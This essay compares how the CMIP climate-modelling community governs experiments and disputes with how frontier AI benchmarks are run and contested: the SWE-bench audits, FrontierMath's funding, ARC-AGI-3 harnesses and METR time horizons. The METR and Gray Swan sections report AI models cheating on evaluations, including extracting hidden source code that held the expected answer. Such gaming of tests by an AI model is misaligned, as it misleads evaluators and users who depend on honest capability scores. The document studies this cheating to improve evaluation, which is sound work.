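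Critics of an experiment's design can also use journal review. CMIP publishes its main designs in *Geoscientific Model Development*, which posts drafts, comments and replies online. When ScenarioMIP submitted its design for CMIP7, one commenter objected that it did not specify which scenario centres should run twice, once with prescribed concentrations and once with prescribed emissions. ScenarioMIP's team agreed that the comparison might depend on the scenario and promised to specify one later in the paper. It hoped that centres would run more than one scenario both ways, but said that limits on computing prevented it from asking them to. The team that wrote the design also decided how much to change it in response to the comment.

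The last channel is the decision log that the CMIP Panel and WIP share. CMIP mentions outcomes in its description of the log, but not reasons or dissenting views. A centre that lost an argument presumably knows the outcome already, so it needs the reasons and dissenting views more.

WIP's 2024 terms include a more useful record, a table of four proposed amendments with ESMO's decision on each and the proposer's reasons for three. ESMO approved three of the amendments, including the procedure for developing software, and rejected the clause on membership during the Fast Track. But the table doesn't give ESMO's reasons, so whoever drafted the rejected clause could not learn from it how to write an acceptable one.

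### No right of appeal

WIP's 2024 terms gave modelling centres no formal right of appeal. The arbitration clause covered only the selection of members, and CMIP's governance page does not describe an appeal procedure for either committee. A centre without a seat could speak at a WIP meeting only if WIP invited it. Even WIP's non-voting members needed the co-chairs' permission to speak before a vote on a matter that concerned them.

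In practice, a centre can write to the co-chairs, ask a sympathetic member of WGCM or ESMO's steering group to raise the matter, or decline to do the work. Declining an optional experiment is better than appealing, because it takes effect at once and the centre does not need to persuade anyone.

Modelling centres cannot simply opt out of rules that apply to everyone. A centre that rejects a file standard cannot publish its non-compliant files on the data network, and a centre that refuses a core experiment needs an exception from the Panel. Complaints about a rule go to the committee that wrote it. CMIP could allow appeals to two people from outside that committee, who would reply in writing by a deadline. This would take little work, and CMIP could limit appeals to decisions that exclude a model or its data.

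### How complaints about burdensome projects created WIP

By 2013, researchers were setting up specialised MIPs faster than data managers could absorb them. That year a group of the data managers wrote to WGCM. A version of their proposal dated March 2014, *Oversight and Governance of Standards for Model Intercomparison Projects and Related Activities* (Balaji, Taylor and colleagues, 2014), describes a "rapidly growing 'cottage industry'" of such projects, some of interest only to small groups.

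The projects' files had stayed reasonably consistent because a few people had personally persuaded the organisers to follow the precedents of CMIP5. Balaji and colleagues expected this informal approach to fail as the number of projects grew. If 15 centres each joined ten projects, and every project required files in a different form, the centres would need 150 separate procedures for preparing data, compared with 15 under a common standard. Users would also have to deal with the inconsistencies that remained.

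The proposal was for a small panel to set the standards, review each project's specifications and endorse those that qualified. The panel was explicitly meant to serve the modelling groups by letting them, through WGCM, "maintain some internal control over the technical requirements imposed by the increasingly burdensome MIPs".

WIP dates its founding to 1 October 2013, when the modelling groups at WGCM's annual meeting supported it unanimously. Their support is unsurprising, because the panel promised the centres more control over the demands others made of them. It does not show that the leaders of the specialised projects were equally pleased, although they too stood to gain if more centres were able to join.

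The people who had complained then led the effort to fix the problem. The original proposal named eight authors, and all of them joined WIP in 2014, according to the membership list in CMIP's *WCRP ESMO Infrastructure Panel (WIP)*. They were more than half of the 13 members who joined that year, and two of them, V. Balaji and Karl Taylor, became the panel's co-chairs. Few other people knew the data systems as well, but a specialised project that found WIP's standards unreasonable would have had to argue with the people who had called such projects burdensome.

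WIP has lasted and has done much of what its founders wanted. It wrote position papers on the technical requirements for CMIP6 and oversaw a single data request for more than 300 experiments. According to the WGCM Infrastructure Panel's website, it also set up a team to coordinate the data centres' managers, and that team had grown to 70 people by the time its leadership changed in 2021. In their proposal, Balaji and colleagues expected the work to take "more than modest time" and wanted secure funding for it, but the panel's members are still volunteers.

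Common standards did not reduce the amount of data projects requested. In December 2020, WGCM asked WIP's co-chairs to set priorities so that not all data would become "high priority", and wondered whether to freeze the list of variables sooner. For CMIP7, CMIP opened the data request to public consultation (CMIP, 2024). CMIP's news page lists nine releases of the request between October 2024 and December 2025, including one that CMIP replaced after four days. Repeated releases let users and centres correct mistakes, but a centre that configures its model early may have to change its output settings several times.

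The founders' political aim has been less successful. They wanted modelling groups to control the technical requirements through WGCM, but WIP now answers to ESMO's steering group. WIP's 2024 terms provided for a stakeholder panel that would give modelling groups another way to influence the requirements, with representatives from both long-standing contributors and newcomers. The September 2025 membership list names only three stakeholders, from CORDEX, DKRZ and an IPCC data group, though CMIP had called for more that July. The centres still have influence through their employees, since WIP's two co-chairs work for the Met Office and Environment Canada. Small or new centres without an employee on WIP have lost more from the change.

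### CMIP6's hottest models

The models in CMIP6 had climate sensitivities from about 1.8 to 5.6 °C. In its 2021 report on the physical science, the IPCC put the likely range at 2.5 to 4 °C, with a best estimate of 3 °C, and the very likely range at 2 to 5 °C. Several models from leading centres had sensitivities above the very likely range. The IPCC based its assessment on observed warming, evidence from past climates and the physics of individual feedbacks, as well as on models.

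This put the centres that had built those models at odds with scientists who considered the models too hot, and left users unsure what to do with the results. CMIP did not rule on the matter, and its rules did not require it to. To enter CMIP6, a centre had to run the core experiments and supply files in the right format. CMIP set no range of acceptable sensitivities, so a model at 5.6 °C had the same standing in the archive as one at 3 °C.

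Each centre's result is evidence, and if CMIP had removed the outliers in advance, scientists could not have investigated why the models disagreed. A limit on acceptable results would also have encouraged centres to tune their models to fall inside it, making the models agree more closely without necessarily making them better.

But the IPCC had to judge the results before anyone used them to advise governments. For the first time, it based its main projections of global temperature on the model results combined with observed warming and its own assessment of climate sensitivity, rather than only on the average and spread of the models. This reduced the influence of the hottest models.

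A few hot models can raise a simple average considerably. Five imaginary models with sensitivities of 2.6, 3.0, 3.1, 5.3 and 5.5 °C have an average of 3.9 °C, but without the two hottest the average is 2.9 °C. A researcher who averages all five has in effect decided, without noticing, to give the hot models the same weight as the others.

In 2022, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues warned in *Nature* that researchers studying the impacts of climate change were still averaging all the models, even though the IPCC no longer did so for global temperature. They suggested leaving out models whose response to rising carbon dioxide fell outside the IPCC's likely range, or comparing models at the same level of warming, whatever year each one reached it. If one model reaches 2 °C in 2040 and another in 2055, a researcher can compare rainfall in the first model around 2040 with rainfall in the second around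 2055. The faster-warming model still contributes its rainfall pattern but no longer makes the projected changes appear earlier.

Leaving out models that exaggerate global warming has drawbacks. Such a model may still simulate the monsoon or Atlantic storms better than one with a moderate sensitivity, and many local impacts depend more on these processes than on the global average. The IPCC also did not rule out a sensitivity above 5 °C, so someone planning for the worst case might want to keep a hot model. For most users, comparing models at the same level of warming is better than leaving some out. But this does not work for questions about timing, such as when a sea wall will be too low, so users with those questions still have to choose which models to include.

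CMIP7 keeps CMIP's decision not to judge, but CMIP's leaders now give users more help. Their March 2025 report to WCRP's JSC describes a working group on how to select and use models, formed with CORDEX and with projects on impacts, ice sheets and glaciers. A joint task team is also working on how to document the limits of CMIP data for particular uses, to reduce misuse.

The Rapid Evaluation Framework will make comparison even easier, because its public dashboard will show how each model compares with observations. Users could easily turn those results into rankings. In *latest news and CMIP7 status*, O'Rourke, the director of CMIP's project office, presents a guide to interpreting the results, which she describes as non-binding. CMIP can leave the verdict open because the IPCC reviews the evidence every few years. A body for AI evaluation that published results without judging them would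 also need someone else to judge them.

### The highest emissions scenario

The dispute over RCP8.5 concerned the inputs to the models. The number is the extra heat the planet would retain in 2100, in watts per square metre. Its successor in CMIP6, SSP5-8.5, used the same figure. Critics argued that cheaper clean energy and stronger climate policies had made such high emissions implausible, and that studies based on these scenarios exaggerated the likely damage.

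When ScenarioMIP began planning for CMIP7, critics thought it was about to repeat the mistake. *Climate Science Is About to Make a Huge Mistake*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares the old scenarios, which ran from 2.6 to 8.5 watts per square metre, with those proposed in 2024, which ran from 2.0 to 7.0. It concludes that the two sets look much the same. It also quotes the modellers' acknowledgement that people had questioned the plausibility of both the highest and the lowest scenarios in CMIP6.

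AEI's comparison is too harsh, because the top of the range fell by 1.5 watts per square metre and the range narrowed from 5.9 to 5.0. But the article's point about priorities is fair, because the planners had put a very high and a very low scenario first, and neither was meant to be the most likely future.

ScenarioMIP argues that a high scenario lets scientists explore severe impacts. O'Rourke describes the new one as "as high as plausible". Lower emissions do not guarantee modest warming, because the climate's response is uncertain. CMIP says the new top scenario has lower emissions over the century than its predecessors but that warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100. A planner who looked only at a middle scenario would miss that possibility.

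A later AEI article, *The Apocalypse Machine Rolls On*, puts the new scenario's emissions at about 110 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2100 and its warming at about 3.5 °C. It objects that nobody had formally assessed what was plausible. AEI argues that without such an assessment, the modellers will choose the "highest plausible scenario" on unknown grounds, and that they have a professional preference for extreme scenarios.

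This is the critics' best argument. ScenarioMIP can reasonably reply that nobody can calculate the probability of human decisions over 75 years. But it could state what would make a scenario too high, for example a rate of growth in coal use that no large economy has ever sustained. Without such a test, designers and critics arguing over whether a scenario is "plausible" may never find out whether they disagree about facts or only about how unlikely a future must be before it is not worth simulating.

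### WCRP's endorsement and what changed afterwards

ScenarioMIP's steering committee designed the scenarios, WGCM endorsed them, and the JSC then endorsed them too, as CMIP (2025) announced on 19 February. The JSC seldom issues such endorsements, and this statement is the only document on WCRP's list of them. In it, WCRP calls the scenarios "scientifically rigorous" and describes the highest as a sign of policy failure, but does not set out a test of plausibility or respond to the critics.

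The endorsement also came before the journal's public discussion had closed, and one comment is dated the following day. According to input4MIPs, ScenarioMIP had responded to the comments by October, adding a scenario and renaming two others.

| Endorsed in February 2025 | Set in October 2025 | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | High emissions, used to explore severe impacts |
| (none) | High-Low | The same path as High until rapid cuts begin around 2050 |
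| Medium | Medium | Current policies |
| Medium-Low | Medium-Low | Stronger action that comes too late to meet the Paris Agreement's goals |
| Low | Low | Warming likely to stay below 2 °C |
| Very Low with Limited Overshoot | Very Low | Rapid cuts, with warming above 1.5 °C for as short a time and by as little as plausible |
| Very Low after High Overshoot | Low to Negative | Slower cuts at first, then large removals of carbon dioxide |

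The new names are clearer, and High-Low is useful for showing how much a late change of course would still achieve. But the JSC had endorsed six scenarios and the centres received seven. WCRP would have done better to wait for the review to finish, or to endorse the procedure first and the final set later.

Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) published the final design in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* on 7 April 2026. The data behind it came from seven teams that model the economy, energy and land use. Several of their models produced a version of each scenario, and one version of each then became the "marker" (ScenarioMIP, 2026). The choice of marker also affects the result, because two teams can start from the same description and arrive at different emissions.

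Critics and designers could each claim some success. The highest scenario is lower than before, which Pielke welcomed as the long overdue retirement of RCP8.5, and the designers kept a scenario at the edge of what they consider plausible. "Retirement" overstates CMIP's power, since old results remain available and CMIP cannot stop anyone from using them. The critics' influence on the outcome is hard to judge because energy costs and policies were changing anyway.

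The CMIP Panel sided with the designers on priorities and strongly encourages centres to run the High and Very Low scenarios first. This is partly because the teams that prepare the data on land use, ozone and nitrogen cannot produce data for all seven scenarios at once, and researchers on ice sheets, regional climate and impacts needed results by July 2026 to contribute to the IPCC's next report. Running the two extremes first gives those researchers the widest range of outcomes soonest.

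But this order could create the problem the critics fear. If centres fall behind schedule, IPCC authors will have many simulations of the two extremes and few of the futures in between. Medium would be the obvious third choice because it shows where current policies lead, although O'Rourke warns that it is neither the most likely future nor a best estimate. In October 2025 CMIP surveyed the centres about the order of the remaining scenarios, which gave them a chance to argue for running Medium third.

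### Agreements that CMIP still lacks

These procedures work only within WCRP. When CMIP disagrees with the data federation or the scenario modellers, no committee stands above both sides.

In March 2025 CMIP's leaders told the JSC that many of the federation's data centres were short of money and staff, which put open access to climate data at risk. That May the JSC adopted an action to develop "a more formal and structured relationship" with the federation, according to WCRP's report on the session. In April 2026 Dunne again listed the lack of a formal agreement among CMIP's "ongoing concerns".

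WIP's co-chairs meet the federation's executive chairs every month, and two of the federation's leaders have non-voting seats on WIP. These arrangements are probably enough for routine problems, but they would not settle who must take over the data if a government closed its data centre, or whose needs come first if the network cannot serve everyone. The United States is especially important here because its Department of Energy funds a group of laboratories that provide much of the federation's capacity.

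The relationship with the scenario modellers has been unsettled for longer. CMIP's leaders trace it to 2006, when the two communities were planning CMIP5. They want closer links so that scenarios arrive on time and the scenario modellers have enough support. The scenario modellers' consortium has had its secretariat at IIASA since 2024, according to Pielke, and IIASA is one of the two institutes that dominate the production of scenario data. Any agreement should therefore specify who handles complaints about IIASA's work.

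WCRP recorded that in April 2026 the JSC asked its secretariat to pursue two "possible" memoranda of understanding, one with the federation and one with the consortium, before its next session in the last quarter of the year. A memorandum would probably not bring in money or be legally binding, but it could set deadlines and name the people who decide what to do when something goes wrong. For instance, it could name who decides whether all centres should restart their simulations if a scenario team has to correct its data after they have begun.

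## Who decides the same questions in frontier AI evaluation today

Frontier AI evaluation has no equivalent of the CMIP Panel. Companies, nonprofits and university groups write their own benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark serves as a standard for as long as enough developers report scores on it. If someone disputes a result, the benchmark's owner usually decides what to do, and nobody else has to agree.

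### How OpenAI adopted and dropped two coding tests

From 2024 to early 2026, the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified came close to being a core test. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the project's programmers fixed it. It must then write a fix that passes tests it cannot see, which check that the fault is gone and that nothing else has broken.

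Some of those tests rejected correct repairs. In 2024 OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 of the problems as SWE-bench Verified. Developers later quoted their SWE-bench Verified scores when they launched new models.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting those scores and advised other developers to stop too. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. It audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In the largest group of faulty problems, the tests required details that the description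 never mentioned, such as a particular function name.

The 59.4% is a share of only the problems that OpenAI picked because o3 struggled with them. It comes to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. Even if the other problems were all sound, a model that could not guess the hidden requirements could score at most about 84%, only three points above the best score.

Models could also pass the faulty tests if they had been trained on the answers. OpenAI had one of its models question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. For some problems, each of the three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem's text. Such a model may also produce the function name that the tests expect, so it gains most on problems that are unfair to models that weren't trained on the answers.

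OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, made by the data company Scale AI. According to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, it withdrew that recommendation on 8 July, the same week it released its model GPT-5.6 Sol. In eight months, frontier models had gone from passing 23.3% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to 80.3%.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the second audit. Software flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated those tasks under a researcher's supervision, and 200 were judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers also reviewed the flagged tasks, five to a task, and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The true figure could be higher, because the engineers did not review the 445 tasks that the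 software had not flagged.

If the engineers were right, only 65.9% of the tasks were sound, but the best model passed 80.3%, so broken tasks that it passed made up at least 14% of the benchmark. Some had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. Models had also copied solutions from the projects' histories, which led the ranking firm Artificial Analysis to drop the benchmark before OpenAI did, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

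Repeating a test does not reveal this kind of fault. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports that CAIS reproduced OpenAI's figures for an earlier model, GPT-5.4, and fixed several bugs in a shared testing framework. This work is good evidence that OpenAI had run the benchmark properly, but two teams can get the same score from the same broken tasks.

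OpenAI made the decision both times. It had some standing to disown SWE-bench Verified, which it had created, but its only authority over Scale AI's benchmark was the quality of its audit. Other developers were free to ignore the advice. In November, Ganhotra (2026) wrote in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that AI companies still used coding scores to promote models and customers still used them to choose tools.

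OpenAI published enough detail for others to check its reasoning, and nothing in the audits suggests that it rigged them. But a company that sells coding models was choosing the industry's coding test. In CMIP, employees of rival centres also choose the core experiments, but no single centre can add or drop one. OpenAI's first audit started from problems that a model failed, which is a good way to find tests that are too strict but will miss tests that are too easy.

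### FrontierMath and the question of who recognises a test

No organisation endorses specialised AI benchmarks the way CMIP once endorsed specialised projects. A new benchmark gains recognition from its maker's reputation and from developers reporting scores on it. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had both but still had two faults that an outside check might have caught early.

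The research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. It kept the problems unpublished so that developers could not train models on them. OpenAI had paid for the work, but Epoch needed its permission to say so. Epoch received that permission shortly before OpenAI announced o3, and then publicly named OpenAI as the funder without explaining who owned the problems or could see them. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding.

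After critics objected, Epoch published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to both the questions and the solutions, except for a set of 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising, where it would see only the questions. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

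People disputed whether one developer should have this access and whether anyone could trust its score. In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's side cited a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the material, and another participant urged Epoch to get it in writing. No outside body ruled on the dispute. Epoch AI admitted it had communicated badly and promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they took part. OpenAI supported the plan for the 50 withheld solutions and kept ownership of the problems.

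The second fault was in the mathematics problems. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI warned in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected version a month later. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the errors affected 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338.

Epoch had the authority to do this because it ran the benchmark. It handled the correction well, announcing the problem before it had finished the review, dating the change and keeping the old version available. But the errors had been in the benchmark for up to 19 months, and few people outside Epoch could have found them. Only 12 of the remaining problems are public. The others are kept secret so that models aren't trained on them, which also prevents outsiders from checking them. OpenAI had access to most of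 the original solutions, so it was much better placed than its competitors to notice a wrong answer.

Researchers have already drafted standards that a recognition process could use. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of language model benchmarks, ends with eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should:

- define what they want to measure
- measure only that
- build a representative set of tasks
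- acknowledge the limits of reused data
- prepare for contamination
- compare models with proper statistics
- analyse errors
- justify the claim that the test measures what they say it does.

Following the advice on analysing errors might have exposed FrontierMath's wrong answers sooner. But none of the eight headings covers who pays for a benchmark or who can see its answers, so the funding dispute would have needed another rule. Ganhotra's proposed norm, "no leaderboard without an audit trail", covers part of this gap. Under it, a leaderboard's operator would publish audit results, checks for leaked answers, any hidden requirements in the tests and a second score on a cleaner subset.

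### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and goals by trying things. People can solve every game. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that makes the benchmark, compares the number of actions a model needs with the number that people needed.

In July 2026 ARC Prize scored GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI objected to the harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again from only its past moves and brief notes. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older material instead of deleting it, a method called compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3%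 to 38.3%.

ARC Prize had chosen a plain harness to test every company's model under the same conditions. OpenAI replied, in effect, that the same conditions can handicap one model more than another. Both arguments are reasonable, since a common harness lets readers compare models, while a company's own harness better represents what its customers will use.

ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer could use. He conceded this created a "potential parity issue" between companies, which he could accept if testers clearly reported the settings and cost.

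When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for keeping reasoning and summarising long conversations. The reasoning effort setting controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
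|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best score was 62.7% under the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's features. Scores under the standard harness depended heavily on the effort setting, while the lowest score with OpenAI's features was 96.7%. ARC Prize decided to publish both kinds of result from then on, each with a label.

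ARC Prize could make that decision because it owns the hidden games and runs the official tests. It counts a score as verified only if it measured the score itself on hidden tasks. Its authority also comes from its published testing policy, which is stricter in several respects than the rules of CMIP's committees. ARC Prize names its donors, who include AI companies. Staff and board members with an interest in a company take no part in decisions about testing it. Three academics review the policy, though not every result, and the board can remove results or ban a company that cheats.

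But ARC Prize does not seem to follow its own policy exactly. The policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, yet every Astra run in ARC Prize's table cost more, from $17,332 to $49,791. The cap may be out of date, but no outside body would require ARC Prize to explain the difference.

OpenAI accepted the ruling, which gave it the second score it had wanted. Its launch post quoted ARC Prize's president saying that Astra had beaten the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels, but the quotation did not mention that this result came from the Provider Adapter harness. Press coverage also left out the label. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness, still a large gain. The Next Web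 admitted making the same mistake in its own launch coverage.

A harness can also change which model scores higher. In November, researchers from several organisations released ShellBench, a test of everyday computer tasks. GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a harness called Pi but lost to it in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The choice of model generally mattered more than the harness, but the harness affected stronger models more than weaker ones.

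### Whether cheating counts as success

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, reported in June 2026, differed widely because the model had often cheated (METR 2026). In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

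| How METR treats an attempt that involves cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve falls to 50%. Long tasks influence the result most for a strong model, but The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. If METR counts cheating as success, the model appears to pass so many long tasks that the curve reaches 50% at a length far beyond that of any task in the suite. If METR discards the attempts that involved cheating, it has no data for several of the most informative tasks.

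METR cannot tell from any of the three rules whether Sol could have done the work without cheating. A model that cheats may be unable to solve the task, or may only have found a quicker way to pass. METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. This is sensible for a headline figure because it gives no credit for breaking the rules, but it could underestimate a dangerous model. METR declined to call any of the estimates robust. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of existing models, based on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

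METR raised this problem itself and controlled the calculation, because the tasks and method were its own, but it depended on OpenAI for access to the model. OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's post under a confidentiality agreement, and could legally block conclusions about risk that relied on private information. METR says the review covered only confidential material and did not change its conclusions. OpenAI allowed all three estimates to be published, but this does not mean it agreed with METR's rule. METR warns readers not to treat the arrangement as "robust formal oversight".

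Another way to handle cheating is to measure it separately. In December, the testing company Gray Swan published cheating rates for models across 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Readers who have a model's cheating rate as well as its capability score can tell when to doubt the score. Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments and keeps editorial control, but it has also developed safety tests with Nvidia, one of the companies whose models it ranks.

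### The case for leaving evaluation decentralised

Independent evaluators fixed several of these problems faster than a committee probably would have. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro without seeking approval. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it. Epoch released a corrected benchmark a month after a public warning, and ARC Prize published results from a second harness within about six weeks of OpenAI's complaint. By comparison, CMIP took more than a decade to make its missing forcing experiments compulsory.

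A central body could also have made matters worse. If it had followed OpenAI's advice in February 2026 and made SWE-bench Pro compulsory, every developer would have had to report scores on a benchmark with about 30% of its tasks broken. The body would have had to admit its mistake within months, possibly against the wishes of companies that scored well. An official benchmark also gives every developer the same target to train for. With several competing benchmarks, a model that does well on only one looks suspicious.

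Outsiders can now also check public tests cheaply, without the makers' permission or a seat on a committee. In December, two researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder reported 63 wrong answers in the official key to MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge. They ran 12 models on 5,406 questions and examined 69 disputed ones, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026).

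These are good reasons not to give one body control over all testing. But the corrections came quickly only after someone started looking for problems. Developers had relied on SWE-bench Verified for 18 months before OpenAI withdrew its support for it. Nobody had a duty to audit the benchmark, and the audit was labor-intensive. Six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems, which makes at least 828 reviews. AI agents reduce this work, but OpenAI used its own agents, so a developer's product helped to decide which tasks were unfair to models. OpenAI sensibly had engineers check the same tasks, but an auditor with no model to sell would be a better safeguard.

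Decentralisation also fails when the owner of a private test is slow to act. Unlike MMLU, which anyone could have checked, FrontierMath was accessible to hardly anyone outside Epoch and OpenAI. The benchmark fixes of 2026 depended mostly on the goodwill of whoever had access. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) profiles Moritz Hardt, who has written a new book on benchmarks and considers them fundamentally broken but fixable.

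### Which decisions need a common owner

The case for a common owner is strongest for the rules on reporting results. ARC Prize, METR and OpenAI can each defend their choice of harness or treatment of cheating, but readers cannot compare scores if every tester chooses differently. A shared rule could require testers to report at least one result under common conditions and allow any number of others. For each result, testers would report the benchmark's version, harness, effort setting, number of attempts, cost and treatment of cheating. In a case like Sol's, the rule would specify which estimate comes first and require the tester to publish the rest.

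The same owner should require a record of changes to published figures. The Next Web reports that after GPT-6 Astra launched, Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found five altered figures. Astra's published rate of false statements on one test went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI attributed such differences to normal variation between test runs, which may be true, but readers should not need archived web pages to learn that a figure has changed.

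Benchmarks also need a common rule for disclosing funding and access, because the people with the most to disclose may have signed contracts that prevent it. If recognised benchmarks had been required to disclose at launch who funded them and who had access to their answers, Epoch would have had a stronger position before it signed, because it could have told OpenAI that secrecy would disqualify FrontierMath.

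Choosing core tests is harder because a bad one could become entrenched. A common owner is still preferable to leaving the choice to the most influential developer, provided that each choice expires unless the owner renews it. Six months would be a reasonable term, given how quickly SWE-bench Pro went from recommended to discredited. The owner would also need the power to commission an audit and suspend a faulty test immediately. For private tests, independent auditors would need access to the tasks.

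Most other decisions can stay with the people who make them now. Anyone should be able to invent a specialist test, run it and publish the results, and benchmark makers can correct their own answer keys as long as they date the changes. No committee needs to rule on what a score means. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Someone who defines the term differently can disagree based on the same two scores.

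## Existing bodies that could govern AI evaluation

Several organisations already do part of the work that needs a common owner. They include a network of government institutes, industry associations, nonprofit evaluators, expert panels and standards bodies. Six questions help to compare them:

- Who appoints the members?
- Who pays?
- Do AI developers have a vote?
- What access to models does the body have?
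- Does it publish its decisions?
- Would developers accept a ruling that went against them?

CMIP itself would get a mixed assessment, because employees of the modelling centres sit on its Panel and its public log records outcomes but not reasons. Giving developers a vote is therefore a fault only when they can outvote everyone else or when the body depends on their fees.

Access to the models matters more in AI evaluation than in climate model intercomparison. Climate modelling centres run the experiments themselves and publish the full output, so the CMIP Panel doesn't need access to their models. AI developers can also test their own models, but they use the scores to compete for customers, and outsiders rarely see the full record of a run.

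### The network of government institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members renamed it in December 2025, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. China is not a member, although Chinese companies make some of the strongest openly available models.

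The founding *Mission Statement* (2024) of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes contains no voting rule, budget or procedure for admitting members. Each government chooses the institute that represents it and presumably pays for that institute's work. The members planned to cooperate on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries, but qualified each plan with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". An institute can therefore stay out of a joint test, or take part without sharing the results of its domestic evaluations.

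The network works by consensus and leaves disagreements open. After meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members published a list of points they agreed on, which appears in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). They agreed that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and that report templates help with this, but not on how flexible a template should be. Individual institutes later wrote essays on some of the open questions. Canada's institute argued for as much transparency as possible, with exceptions for material that could help someone cause harm, such as biological or cyber test sets.

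The network finished its first guidance document around the time of its meeting in Seoul in July 2026. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document covers how to choose benchmarks, how to get the best performance out of a model and how to keep evaluations comparable, including the settings for each run and the scoring criteria. OpenAI and ARC Prize argued about these matters that same month. But the guidance is advice to outside evaluators, who are free to ignore it, and it appeared about 20 months after the network's launch. By comparison, OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Pro less than five months after first recommending it.

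The American role is harder to judge. The US member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits CAISI with founding the network, whereas the mission statement describes a joint launch by all ten members. NIST also says CAISI takes part to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will "advocate for U.S. interests". Every government has interests, and NIST is open about Washington's, but a developer outside the United States could reasonably doubt whether the network's rulings were based on measurement alone.

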